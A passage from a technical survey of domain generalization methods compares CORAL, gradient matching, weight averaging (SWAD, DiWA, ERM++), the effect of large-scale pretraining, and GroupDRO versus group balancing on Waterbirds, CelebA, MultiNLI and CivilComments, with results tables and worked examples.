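|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, wildlife photos (macro F1) | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 32.8 ± 0.1 | 34.6 ± 1.2 |
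| Camelyon17, tissue (accuracy) | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 59.5 ± 7.7 | 75.2 ± 4.4 |
| OGB-MolPCBA, molecules (average precision) | 27.2 ± 0.3 | 17.9 ± 0.5 | 25.8 ± 0.1 |
| FMoW, satellite images (worst-region accuracy) | 32.8 ± 0.5 | 31.0 ± 0.4 | 33.9 ± 0.9 |
| Amazon, reviews (accuracy at the 10th percentile) | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 52.9 ± 0.8 | 53.7 ± 0.6 |
| Py150, program code (accuracy) | 67.9 ± 0.1 | 65.9 ± 0.1 | 68.3 ± 0.1 |
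| PovertyMap, satellite images (correlation) | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.44 ± 0.06 | 0.49 ± 0.05 |

SDG improved CORAL on every dataset, which supports the argument that the penalty had been raising the training loss. CORAL with SDG beat standard training on five of the seven datasets. Sener and Koltun count six, but their table has it 0.1 points behind on Amazon. The leads on iWildCam and Py150 are clear, those on Camelyon17 and FMoW are about two standard errors, and the one on PovertyMap could easily be chance. On Camelyon17, the 75.2% is also far below the roughly 92% that a linear classifier reached on frozen pretrained features.

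On DomainBed, SDG raised CORAL's average accuracy from 67.5% to 68.2% and V-REx's from 65.6% to 67.7%. More than half of V-REx's gain came from DomainNet, where SDG raised its accuracy from 33.6%, seven points below standard training, to 41.8%. A large gain there is expected if the V-REx penalty interferes with learning the dataset's 345 classes.

SDG is slower because it needs a separate gradient for each domain. One pass through Camelyon17 took 72 minutes instead of 19.

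A more basic limit is that the constraint assumes the best model on the training domains can also do well on the test domain. Sener and Koltun say the method makes no sense when these goals conflict. On Colored MNIST, the model with the lowest training loss uses color, so the constraint rules out classifying by shape. CORAL with SDG scored 52.5% there. Training-domain selection has a similar effect, since it rejects any penalty strong enough to lower accuracy on the training domains. That may be why CORAL never fell far behind standard training on DomainBed.

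### Matching gradients

Some methods apply the same idea to gradients. If one domain's gradient for two weights is (2, 3) and another's is (2, −3), the gradients match on the first weight and have opposite signs on the second. Their inner product, $2\times 2-3\times 3=-5$, is negative because the second term outweighs the first. Fish adds a term to the training loss that rewards a large inner product between the domains' gradients, which favors changes that help all domains. Fishr instead matches the variance of the gradients across domains.

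*Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that the practical version of Fish, which updates the network on one domain after another, makes the direction of training fluctuate. The paper's method, POGM, trains a separate copy of the network on each domain, starting from the same weights, and records the change in each copy's weights. The average of these changes is roughly the update standard training would make. POGM adds a correction that favors the domains that agree least with the average, and limits the size of the correction so that training stays close to the standard path.

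Under oracle selection, the DomainBed averages are 68.7% for standard training, 69.1% for Fish, 70.8% for Fishr and 71.7% for POGM. About three quarters of Fishr's lead over standard training comes from Colored MNIST, where it scored 68.8% against 57.8%. POGM also gained on photographs, scoring 82.0% against 77.6% on VLCS and 70.0% against 66.4% on Office-Home. But Do and colleagues describe using a ResNet-18 for these two datasets, while the baseline scores come from DomainBed's larger ResNet-50, so the results are not directly comparable.

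The leads largely disappear under training-domain selection. Fish averaged 67.1%, against 66.6% for standard training. Do and colleagues report POGM's scores under this rule only for experiments that vary one setting at a time. Those averages range from 64.6% to 66.9%, all below CORAL's 67.5%.

Researchers have combined the weight-averaging method SWAD with both CORAL and the gradient-matching method POGM. Adding SWAD raised POGM's oracle score on PACS from 88.4% to 91.2%. That 2.8-point gain is seven times CORAL's oracle gain over standard training on the same dataset.

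## Weight averaging on DomainBed: SWAD, DiWA and their rivals

SWAD averages a network's weights from many steps of one training run and uses the result as the final model. DiWA averages the weights of models from separate training runs. On the five DomainBed datasets of photographs and drawings, both methods beat standard training of the same length by two to three points. Their gains also hold when models are selected using validation data from the training domains. CORAL's lead was about one point over the original, weaker baseline. Because SWAD changes neither the network nor the training loss, researchers can combine it with CORAL or POGM. But neither SWAD nor DiWA uses domain labels in its loss, so it is not obvious that they are domain generalization methods.

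### How SWAD works

*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) builds on an older technique, stochastic weight averaging (SWA). SWA first trains a network as usual, then continues at a high or cyclical learning rate and saves the weights every few passes through the data. The final model is the average of these saved weights, usually fewer than ten sets. SWA is poorly suited to DomainBed, where training is so short (less than two passes for DomainNet) that there are few sets of weights to average. On small datasets such as PACS, the network also starts to overfit within a few passes, so the late weights that SWA averages are poor.

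SWAD therefore collects the weights after every step and uses the loss on held-out data from the training domains to decide where to start and stop. Write $L_t$ for this validation loss at check $t$. The start $t_s$ is the first check at which the loss is the lowest of $N_s$ consecutive checks,

$$L_{t_s}=\min_{0\le i<N_s}L_{t_s+i},$$

and the end $t_e$ is the first later check from which the loss stays above a tolerance for $N_e$ checks,

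$$\min_{0\le i<N_e}L_{t_e+i}>r\,L_{t_s}.$$

Cha and colleagues set $N_s=3$, $N_e=6$ and $r=1.3$ (1.2 on VLCS).

Suppose the validation loss at successive checks is 0.50, 0.35, 0.30, 0.32, 0.31, 0.36, 0.38, 0.40, 0.41, 0.42, 0.45, 0.44 and 0.47. Averaging starts at the third check, because 0.30 is lower than the next two values. The tolerance is $1.3\times 0.30=0.39$. The loss exceeds it for six checks in a row, starting at the eighth, so averaging ends at the eighth check. With a check every 100 steps, SWAD averages about 500 sets of weights. The result is one ordinary network, so prediction takes no more compute than after standard training.

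Both of SWAD's changes to SWA helped. SWAD's accuracy averaged 83.0% across PACS and VLCS, compared with 82.2% when it collected weights only every 100 steps and 81.7% when it used a fixed window over the last 1,000 steps.

### The flat-minimum argument

Cha and colleagues explain SWAD's success by the shape of the training loss around the final weights. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and sharp if it rises quickly. In a new domain the loss surface moves, so the weights that worked best in training are no longer at the bottom. Suppose the loss rises as $50d^2$ with distance $d$ from a sharp minimum and as $d^2$ from a flat one. If the surface moves by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 at the sharp minimum and by 0.01 at the flat one. Standard training tends to stop at the edge of a flat region, and averaging the weights from many training steps gives a point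 nearer the middle.

They support this with a bound on the loss $R^{D+1}$ in the test domain. For losses between 0 and 1, it holds with high probability that

$$R^{D+1}(\theta)<\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma}\hat R(\theta+\Delta)+\frac{1}{2D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\mathrm{Div}(P^d,P^{D+1})+\text{a term for limited data}.$$

The first term is the worst training loss within a distance $\gamma$ of the weights $\theta$, which is small at a flat minimum. $\mathrm{Div}$ measures how different two domains are, from 0 for identical domains to 2 for domains that never produce the same input. Photographs and sketches are almost always distinguishable, so for them the second term is close to 1. The loss can't exceed 1, so the bound then guarantees almost nothing. The bound also assumes that the correct label for a given input is the same in every domain.

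On PACS, Cha and colleagues measured how much the loss rises at a fixed distance from the final weights. SWAD found the flattest solution in every comparison.

In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) object that flatness and the distance between domains are separate terms in the bound. Flatness should then help as much on the training domains as on a new one, so it doesn't explain why averaging does so well under a shift.

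Their other objection concerns sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for flat minima by minimizing the worst loss near the current weights. In the experiments of Cha and colleagues, average accuracy on the five datasets was 64.5% for SAM, 66.9% for SWAD and 65.5% for the two combined. If flatness were the cause, adding SAM to SWAD should not have lowered accuracy. When Ramé and colleagues added SAM to a simple moving average of the weights on Office-Home, the minimum became flatter but accuracy didn't rise. Flatness may still contribute, since SAM alone beat the original standard training baseline by 1.2 points, but it can't be the main reason that averaging works.

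### Bias, variance, covariance and locality

Ramé and colleagues explain the gain by comparing weight averaging with an ensemble, which runs several networks and averages their predictions. If the networks' weights are close together, the network with the average weights gives nearly the same output as the ensemble. The differences between each network's weights and the average sum to zero, so their first-order effects on the output cancel. The remaining difference between the two outputs grows with the square of $\Delta$, the largest distance between any network's weights and the average.

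This allows them to carry over a known formula for the error of an ensemble. For $M$ networks from equally distributed training procedures, the expected squared error on the test domain is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{bias}^2+\frac{1}{M}\,\text{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}\Big]+O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

- Bias is the difference between the correct output and the average output over all possible training runs. Averaging more networks leaves it unchanged.
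- Variance measures how much the output differs from run to run.
- Covariance measures how far two networks err in the same direction.
- The last term is the locality condition. $\bar\Delta^2$ is the expected value of $\Delta^2$, and the formula is accurate only if it is small.

If training runs output 0.7 on average for an image whose correct output is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.16. A single network then has an expected squared error of 0.25. The table shows the error after averaging $M$ networks, ignoring the locality term.

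| Networks averaged | Covariance 0 (independent errors) | Covariance 0.04 | Covariance 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.170 | 0.190 | 0.230 |
| 5 | 0.122 | 0.154 | 0.218 |
| 20 | 0.098 | 0.136 | 0.212 |
| 60 | 0.093 | 0.132 | 0.211 |
| No limit | 0.090 | 0.130 | 0.210 |

The error can't fall below the squared bias plus the covariance. Sixty networks with a covariance of 0.12 do worse than two with a covariance of 0.04, so making the networks more different helps more than adding similar ones. SWAD averages weights from a single run, with the same settings and the same order of images, so their errors are highly correlated. This may also explain why SAM hurt, since Ramé and colleagues found that weights from different points of a SAM run make much more similar predictions than weights from a standard run.

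The DiWA paper also links bias and variance to kinds of shift. Under a correlation shift, every run learns the training data's relation between input and label, so the error is mostly bias. Under a diversity shift, the training data constrain predictions on the test images less, so the runs disagree more and variance rises. The paper's proof that variance grows with the distance between training and test images assumes a very wide network and training images that are almost unrelated to each other, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

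### DiWA

Diverse Weight Averaging (DiWA) lowers the covariance by averaging networks from different runs:

1. Start every run from the same pretrained network and the same classifier layer.
2. Train 20 models with different learning rates, dropout and weight decay, and with different orders of images.
3. From each run, keep the weights with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains.
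4. Average all 20 sets of weights. In a variant, add them in order of validation accuracy and keep only those that don't lower the accuracy of the average.

Of the 20 models from DomainBed's hyperparameter search, standard training keeps the best and discards the rest, while DiWA uses them all.

Averaging the weights of separately trained networks usually fails, because two networks can store the same features in different weights. Networks that start from the same pretrained weights tend to stay close enough for averaging to work. Ramé and colleagues tested the limits of this on the art images of Office-Home, where a single model reached 62.9% accuracy. The table gives the accuracy from combining 20 models.

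| Training runs | Average of weights | Average of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting classifier, similar hyperparameters | 67.3 ± 0.2 | 66.1 ± 0.1 |
| Different starting classifiers | 65.0 ± 0.5 | 67.5 ± 0.3 |
| Widely different hyperparameters | 56.6 ± 0.9 | 64.3 ± 0.4 |

Starting from different classifiers improved the ensemble of predictions but made the average of weights worse. With widely different hyperparameters, the averaged network was worse than a single model. The locality condition therefore limits how much diversity DiWA can use.

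Ensemble of Averages, which Arpit, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2021, averages the weights within each run from step 100 to the end, then averages the predictions of several such networks. Every prediction requires running all the networks, but their weights don't need to be close to each other. Averaging within one run needs none of SWAD's three extra settings and does nearly as well, at 66.5% against 66.9%. Ramé and colleagues quote 66.8% for an ensemble of six separately trained networks without any weight averaging.

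### Scores on DomainBed

All results below use a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and training-domain model selection. Error bars show variation over three data splits. "Better start" means that the researchers first trained the classifier layer alone and started every run from it.

| Method | Runs in the final model | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
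| Standard training, DomainBed's figures | 1 | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 63.3 |
| Standard training, re-run by Cha and colleagues | 1 | 84.2 ± 0.1 | 77.3 ± 0.1 | 67.6 ± 0.2 | 47.8 ± 0.6 | 44.0 ± 0.1 | 64.2 |
| SWAD | 1 | 88.1 ± 0.1 | 79.1 ± 0.1 | 70.6 ± 0.2 | 50.0 ± 0.3 | 46.5 ± 0.1 | 66.9 |
| Standard training, better start | 1 | 85.9 ± 0.6 | 78.1 ± 0.5 | 69.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 1.8 | 44.3 ± 0.2 | 65.6 |
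| DiWA, better start | 20 | 88.7 ± 0.2 | 78.4 ± 0.2 | 72.1 ± 0.2 | 51.4 ± 0.6 | 47.4 ± 0.2 | 67.6 |
| DiWA, better start | 60 | 89.0 | 78.6 | 72.8 | 51.9 | 47.7 | 68.0 |

The version with 60 models pools the runs from all three data splits, so there is no variation to report.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Cha and colleagues report that SWAD beats DomainBed's published result for standard training by 3.6 points and their own re-run by 2.7. The difference comes mostly from DomainNet, where they tripled the number of training steps and the accuracy of standard training rose from 40.9% to 44.0%. DiWA with 60 models beats the published baseline by 4.7 points, but it beats standard training with the same improved starting classifier by 2.4. About half of DiWA's apparent gain therefore comes from longer training, milder hyperparameters and the starting classifier.

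The remaining gains are larger than the error on most datasets. SWAD's lead over the re-run baseline ranges from 1.8 points on VLCS to 3.9 on PACS. Even on Terra Incognita, where scores vary most, its lead of 2.2 points is about three standard errors. DiWA with 20 models gained about three points on PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, but its gains of 0.3 points on VLCS and 1.0 on Terra Incognita were within the error. On the LabelMe photographs in VLCS, averaging 60 models lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 62.4%.

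Adding models gave diminishing gains, as the formula predicts. From the better starting point, DiWA averaged 67.1% with five models, 67.6% with 20 and 68.0% with 60. The 60 models also used some extra data between them, because the three splits hold out different images for validation. Averaging the predictions of the 20 models gave 67.2%, so DiWA matched an ordinary ensemble with a twentieth of the computation per prediction.

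### Colored MNIST

Ramé and colleagues also tested averaging on Colored MNIST, using DomainBed's small network for digits. They predicted it would fail because the dataset has a correlation shift.

| Method | Average, training-domain selection | Reversed domain | Average, oracle selection | Reversed domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 51.7 ± 0.2 | 10.3 ± 0.2 | 55.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.9 |
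| Moving average within a run | 50.3 ± 0.0 | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 50.4 ± 0.1 | 10.2 ± 0.0 |
| DiWA, 20 models | 50.8 ± 0.4 | 10.6 ± 0.1 | 50.8 ± 0.4 | 10.6 ± 0.1 |

Every run learns to follow color, so the models misclassify the same images and averaging them doesn't correct the errors. Under oracle selection, averaging was worse than standard training. Oracle selection can pick the rare run that relies less on color, but averaging all 20 runs loses that run's advantage. The variant of DiWA that picks its models by validation accuracy tied with standard training at 55.7%, because it kept only a few models. IRM's penalty did help on the reversed domain under oracle selection.

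### A better way to train, or a win for domain generalization?

Like standard training on DomainBed, SWAD uses domain labels only to fill each batch with 32 images from every training domain. It also helps without a change of domain. In a separate PACS experiment by Cha and colleagues, SWAD raised in-distribution accuracy from 96.6% to 97.7% and test-domain accuracy from 85.3% to 87.1%. The test-domain gain is larger in points, but SWAD removed about a third of the in-distribution errors and only an eighth of the test-domain errors. On ImageNet, which has no domains, it raised accuracy from 76.5% to 77.0%, and from 36.7% to 38.8% on a version with drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the objects.

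Other techniques that help in-distribution don't always help on new domains. CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training image into another, raised in-distribution accuracy on PACS by 1.0 points but lowered test-domain accuracy by 1.5. SWAD's result is therefore useful to someone facing a new domain, even though the method was not designed around domains.

Results with CORAL give an idea of how much domain labels help a model that already uses averaging. Adding CORAL to SWAD raised average accuracy from 66.9% to 67.3%, with most of the gain on Terra Incognita and Office-Home. Ramé and colleagues saw a similar effect on the Office-Home art pictures, where DiWA reached 67.3 ± 0.2 with models from standard training and 67.7 ± 0.2 with models trained with CORAL. A mix of models from standard training, CORAL and Mixup did best, at 68.4 ± 0.4. Ramé and colleagues attribute this partly to diversity,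 since models trained with different objectives differ more in their errors.

### ERM++

If averaging is simply better training, a fair baseline should include it. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, built such a baseline. It minimizes the same average loss as standard training but changes the rest of the procedure:

- Training continues until validation accuracy stops improving, cuts the learning rate to a tenth, and repeats this until the third stall, with a cap of four times DomainBed's usual length.
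- A second training run of the same length then uses all the data, including the images previously held out for validation.
- The network starts from ImageNet weights that other researchers trained with AugMix, a technique that makes a network give consistent answers on altered copies of an image.
- The classifier layer trains alone for several hundred steps before the rest of the network.
- The final model is the average of the weights over the run.
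- The network's normalization layers keep adapting to each batch, which adds noise that can limit overfitting.

ERM++ averaged 68.9% accuracy with a ResNet-50, compared with 68.0% for DiWA, 66.9% for SWAD and 64.5% for CORAL. The best earlier result was 68.1%, from SWAD combined with MIRO, a method that keeps a network's features close to those of the pretrained model. ERM++ led clearly on Office-Home and DomainNet but was behind DiWA on VLCS and Terra Incognita.

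| Component removed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.9 |
| Weight averaging | 65.9 |
| AugMix starting weights (replaced by the usual ones) | 67.6 |
| Second run on all the data | 67.7 |
| Adapting normalization layers | 68.3 |
| Automatic training length | 68.4 |
| Separate start for the classifier | 68.7 |

Weight averaging matters most. Without it, accuracy on PACS fell from 89.8% to 72.3%, probably because the longer training overfits or destroys pretrained features. On VLCS, though, removing it raised accuracy from 78.0% to 79.8%.

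ERM++'s lead over the specialized methods also depends on the starting weights. With the usual ones, it scores 67.6%, about half a point below DiWA and the combination of MIRO and SWAD. Teterwak and colleagues say it still matches earlier work, which is reasonable if a gap that small is ignored. A version of ERM++ with DomainBed's usual training length reached 68.4%, while DiWA needs about 15 times as much computation.

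The benefit of the second run is less certain. Nearly all of it comes from DomainNet, where accuracy fell by five points without the extra data. That is a large gain from a quarter more images, and SWAD with the other ERM++ components reached 49.7% on DomainNet with the smaller training set, only about a point below the full ERM++. Some of the five points may therefore have another cause.

Specialized methods add little to the stronger baseline, ERM++. It averaged 69.3% with DiWA and 69.4% with MIRO, about half a point more than it did alone. DiWA had added 3.8 points to the older baseline of 64.2%, and MIRO had added 1.7. A smaller gain from DiWA is to be expected, because ERM++ already averages weights.

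The choice of pretrained weights changed the results more than these methods did. Teterwak and colleagues compared four sets of ImageNet weights for the same ResNet-50, and average accuracy across the five datasets ranged from 62.3% to 68.4%. The lowest score came from weights that reach 80.4% on ImageNet, where the AugMix weights score lower. With a vision transformer, the average ranged from 65.3% for ImageNet weights to 78.6% for DINOv2 weights, which were pretrained on 142 million unlabeled images.

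### How much of the gain comes from pretraining

These differences suggest that published improvements may come from better pretrained models instead of better methods. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tested this by splitting the test images according to how well the pretrained model already understood them. They used an open version of CLIP with a vision transformer, pretrained on 400 million captioned images. Such a model turns an image and a text into lists of numbers, $f_I(I)$ and $f_T(T)$, that are similar if the text describes the image. For each test image and a text such as "a photo of a dog" with the correct class, the researchers computed

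$$\text{alignment}=\frac{\langle f_I(I),f_T(T)\rangle}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|}$$

before any training on the DomainBed data. They discarded images with a score below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.40, which often contained the name of the class as written text. They counted the rest as aligned if the score was at least 0.21 and as misaligned otherwise. They chose 0.21 by looking at where accuracy began to rise, and they describe the choice as somewhat subjective.

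Each method was trained on all the data from the training domains, with its developers' recommended settings. The table gives test-domain accuracy averaged over the five datasets.

| Method | Aligned images | Misaligned images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no further training | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| Standard training | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 | 72.2 |
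| Moving average of weights | 79.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 | 75.0 |
| MIRO with moving average | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Model also trained on the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

CLIPood keeps both the weights and the outputs close to those of the pretrained model. Compared with standard training, SWAD gained 7.5 points on aligned images and 4.1 on misaligned ones, the moving average 8.7 and 6.0, MIRO 10.6 and 5.4, and CLIPood 13.6 and 10.1. CORAL did worse than standard training on both. The table has no error bars, so differences of a point or less between methods mean little.

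Standard training on DomainBed lowered the pretrained model's accuracy by six points, and much of the gain from averaging here is a recovery of that loss. SWAD beat the pretrained model by only 0.7 points on average, and this lead came entirely from Terra Incognita, where SWAD scored 49.0% and the pretrained model 33.2%. On the other four datasets, both SWAD and the moving average scored below the pretrained model. These results fit Teterwak and colleagues' earlier suggestion, in the ERM++ work, that an average including early weights stays closer to the pretrained network and so forgets less.

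In the pretraining study, Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretrained features and don't learn new ones that carry over to other domains. The gap to a model that also trained on the test domain supports this conclusion. CLIPood trails that model by 6.3 points on aligned images, and MIRO with the moving average trails it by 18.6 points on misaligned images. But more than half of the second gap comes from Terra Incognita, where the best method scored 24.9% on misaligned images and the model trained on the test domain scored 83.2%. On the other four datasets, the gap on misaligned images averages about nine points. Misaligned images are also harder, since even the model trained on the test domain did 15 points worse on them, and their objects tend to be smaller. And the methods that stay close to the pretrained model beat standard training on misaligned images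 by up to ten points, so they don't only reuse pretrained features.

The split also changes the ranking of recent methods. CLIPood leads the older combination of MIRO and the moving average by 0.4 points on all images, but the two are level on the misaligned images. CLIPood's lead comes from images that the pretrained model already matched to the right class.

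## Waterbirds: training for the worst group when groups are labelled

Unlike weight averaging, which needs no information about the shortcut, group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) needs every training example labelled with both its class and its shortcut. It uses these labels to put more weight on the kind of example the network does worst on. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset they built for this purpose. GroupDRO raised accuracy on the hardest kind of image from 63.7% to 91.4%. Later researchers got most of that gain, and sometimes all of it, by running standard training on balanced data.

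### The four groups

Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (an ocean or lake) or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of each class appears on its usual background, water for waterbirds and forest for landbirds, so a model can use the background as a shortcut. Class and background define four groups.

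| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |

A classifier that looks only at the background gets every image in the two small groups wrong but is still 95% accurate on average, because those groups make up only 5% of the data. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the standard way was 97.3% accurate on average but only 60.0% accurate on its worst group. If that group was the waterbirds on land, its errors lowered average accuracy by about half a point.

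Waterbirds on land are hard to classify because the class proportions reinforce the shortcut. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by about 62 to 1 among training images with a land background, while waterbirds outnumber landbirds by only about 6 to 1 among those with a water background.

In the test set, half of each class appears on each background, so that there are enough images to measure accuracy for every group. To calculate average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, so the average reflects the mix of groups in training. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four group accuracies.

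They also used two existing datasets. In CelebA (162,770 celebrity portraits), the task is to recognize blond hair and the shortcut is gender. Only 1,387 portraits show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is words such as "no" and "never", which are common in contradictions.

### Minimizing the worst group's loss

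Let $\hat R_g(\theta)$ be the average training loss on the $n_g$ examples of group $g$ for a network with weights $\theta$. Standard training minimizes $\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\hat R_g(\theta)$, so on Waterbirds the loss on waterbirds on land counts for 1.2% of the total. GroupDRO minimizes the largest of the group losses:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \hat R_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g} q_g\,\hat R_g(\theta),$$

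where the $q_g$ are group weights that are at least zero and add up to one. The two forms are equal because a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the largest value. The second form also shows what the method protects against. A network with a low worst-group loss has a low loss on every possible mixture of the groups, including mixtures very different from the training data.

Jumping to the worst group at every step made training unstable in the researchers' tests, so their algorithm shifts the weights gradually:

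1. Start with equal weights for all groups.
2. Pick a group at random, draw an example from it, and compute the loss $\ell$.
3. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta_q\ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Update the network with the usual gradient for that example, multiplied by the group's weight.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose the loss is 0.1 for each of the two large groups, 0.5 for landbirds on water and 2.0 for waterbirds on land, and the step size is 0.1. If the losses stayed the same while the algorithm drew each group ten times, the weights would go from 25% each to 10%, 10%, 15% and 66%. In real training, the loss for waterbirds on land falls as the group's weight grows, which slows the weight's growth.

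The algorithm takes less than 5% longer than standard training for the same number of passes through the data. Sagawa and colleagues prove that it converges when the loss is convex, but the loss of a neural network is not.

### Average error against worst-case error

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) gives a small example, with only two possible classifiers, in which the two objectives disagree. One classifier is wrong 30% of the time on every domain. The other makes no errors on half of the domains and is wrong 50% of the time on the rest.

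| Classifier | Error on half of the domains | Error on the other half | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Uneven | 0% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

Standard training picks the uneven classifier, whose 50% error on half of the domains is no better than guessing between the two labels. Worst-case training picks the steady classifier instead.

Worst-case training can also be a bad choice because it does not depend on how common the difficult domains are. Standard training would switch to the steady classifier only if difficult domains made up more than 60% of the total. Worst-case training would choose it even if only one domain in a hundred were difficult, giving an average error of 30% instead of 0.5%.

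The same trade-off arises on Waterbirds. After tuning both methods, Sagawa and colleagues report 97.0% average accuracy and 63.7% worst-group accuracy for standard training, compared with 93.5% and 91.4% for GroupDRO. If waterbirds on land are the worst group for both networks and the other groups keep their relative sizes, GroupDRO is more accurate overall only when waterbirds on land make up more than about 12% of the new images, ten times their share in training.

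### Why a large network needs strong regularization

A large network can fit every training example, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so there is no worst group left to upweight, and a network that is optimal for standard training is also optimal for GroupDRO. Accuracy on new images still differs between groups, because a network can memorize those 56 images without learning to recognize other waterbirds on land.

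Sagawa and colleagues prevented this with regularization, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. On Waterbirds, they either made the penalty on large weights 10,000 times as strong as usual or trained for one pass through the data instead of 300. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and regularization | Average, standard training | Average, GroupDRO | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, GroupDRO |
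|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, short training | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, usual | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, short training | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

With the usual regularization, GroupDRO gained nothing over standard training on CelebA but was 16.9 points ahead on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues nonetheless describe the two methods as performing similarly in this setting.

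Regularization helped GroupDRO but hurt standard training. When a network cannot fit every training example, standard training misclassifies the rare ones because they affect the average loss least. With the strong penalty, standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 35.7% on the Waterbirds training images, compared with 97.5% for GroupDRO. The largest gaps in the table therefore come from comparing GroupDRO with a weakened baseline.

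Even with regularization, small groups lose more accuracy between training and test than large ones. With the strong penalty, GroupDRO's accuracy fell by 15.4 points on the smallest Waterbirds group and by 1.0 on the largest. The researchers therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a tuned constant. At $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss on the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss on the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

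### Balancing the groups

A simpler way to use group labels is to train in the standard way but sample every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues tried this as a baseline, and it reached worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for GroupDRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, below both standard training (66.4%) and GroupDRO (77.7%).

They also give a theoretical reason to prefer GroupDRO to weighting examples. For convex losses, some fixed set of example weights always gives the same solution as worst-case training. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. In their example with two data points, worst-case training reaches a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights gives a worst loss of 1.0.

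Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared the methods again with more tuning. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset and ran each combination five times. They added CivilComments, a dataset of online comments where the task is to recognize toxic ones and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion. They also tested discarding examples until every group was as small as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds. The table gives worst-group test accuracy with standard deviations.

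| Training method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 |
| Classes sampled equally | no | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 |
| Groups sampled equally | yes | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 |
| Groups cut to equal size | yes | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 |
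| GroupDRO | yes | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 |

GroupDRO averaged 80.5% over the four datasets, and training on equal-size groups averaged 78.8%. GroupDRO's lead came entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, training on equal-size groups was ahead by 0.9 points on average. It was also about seven times faster per pass.

Training on equal-size groups was also the only method that lost little without strong regularization, dropping 1.5 points while GroupDRO dropped 10.3. Extra weight on an example has no lasting effect once the network fits it perfectly. Discarding images to equalize the groups changes the training data, so the background stops predicting the class even for a network that memorizes every image.

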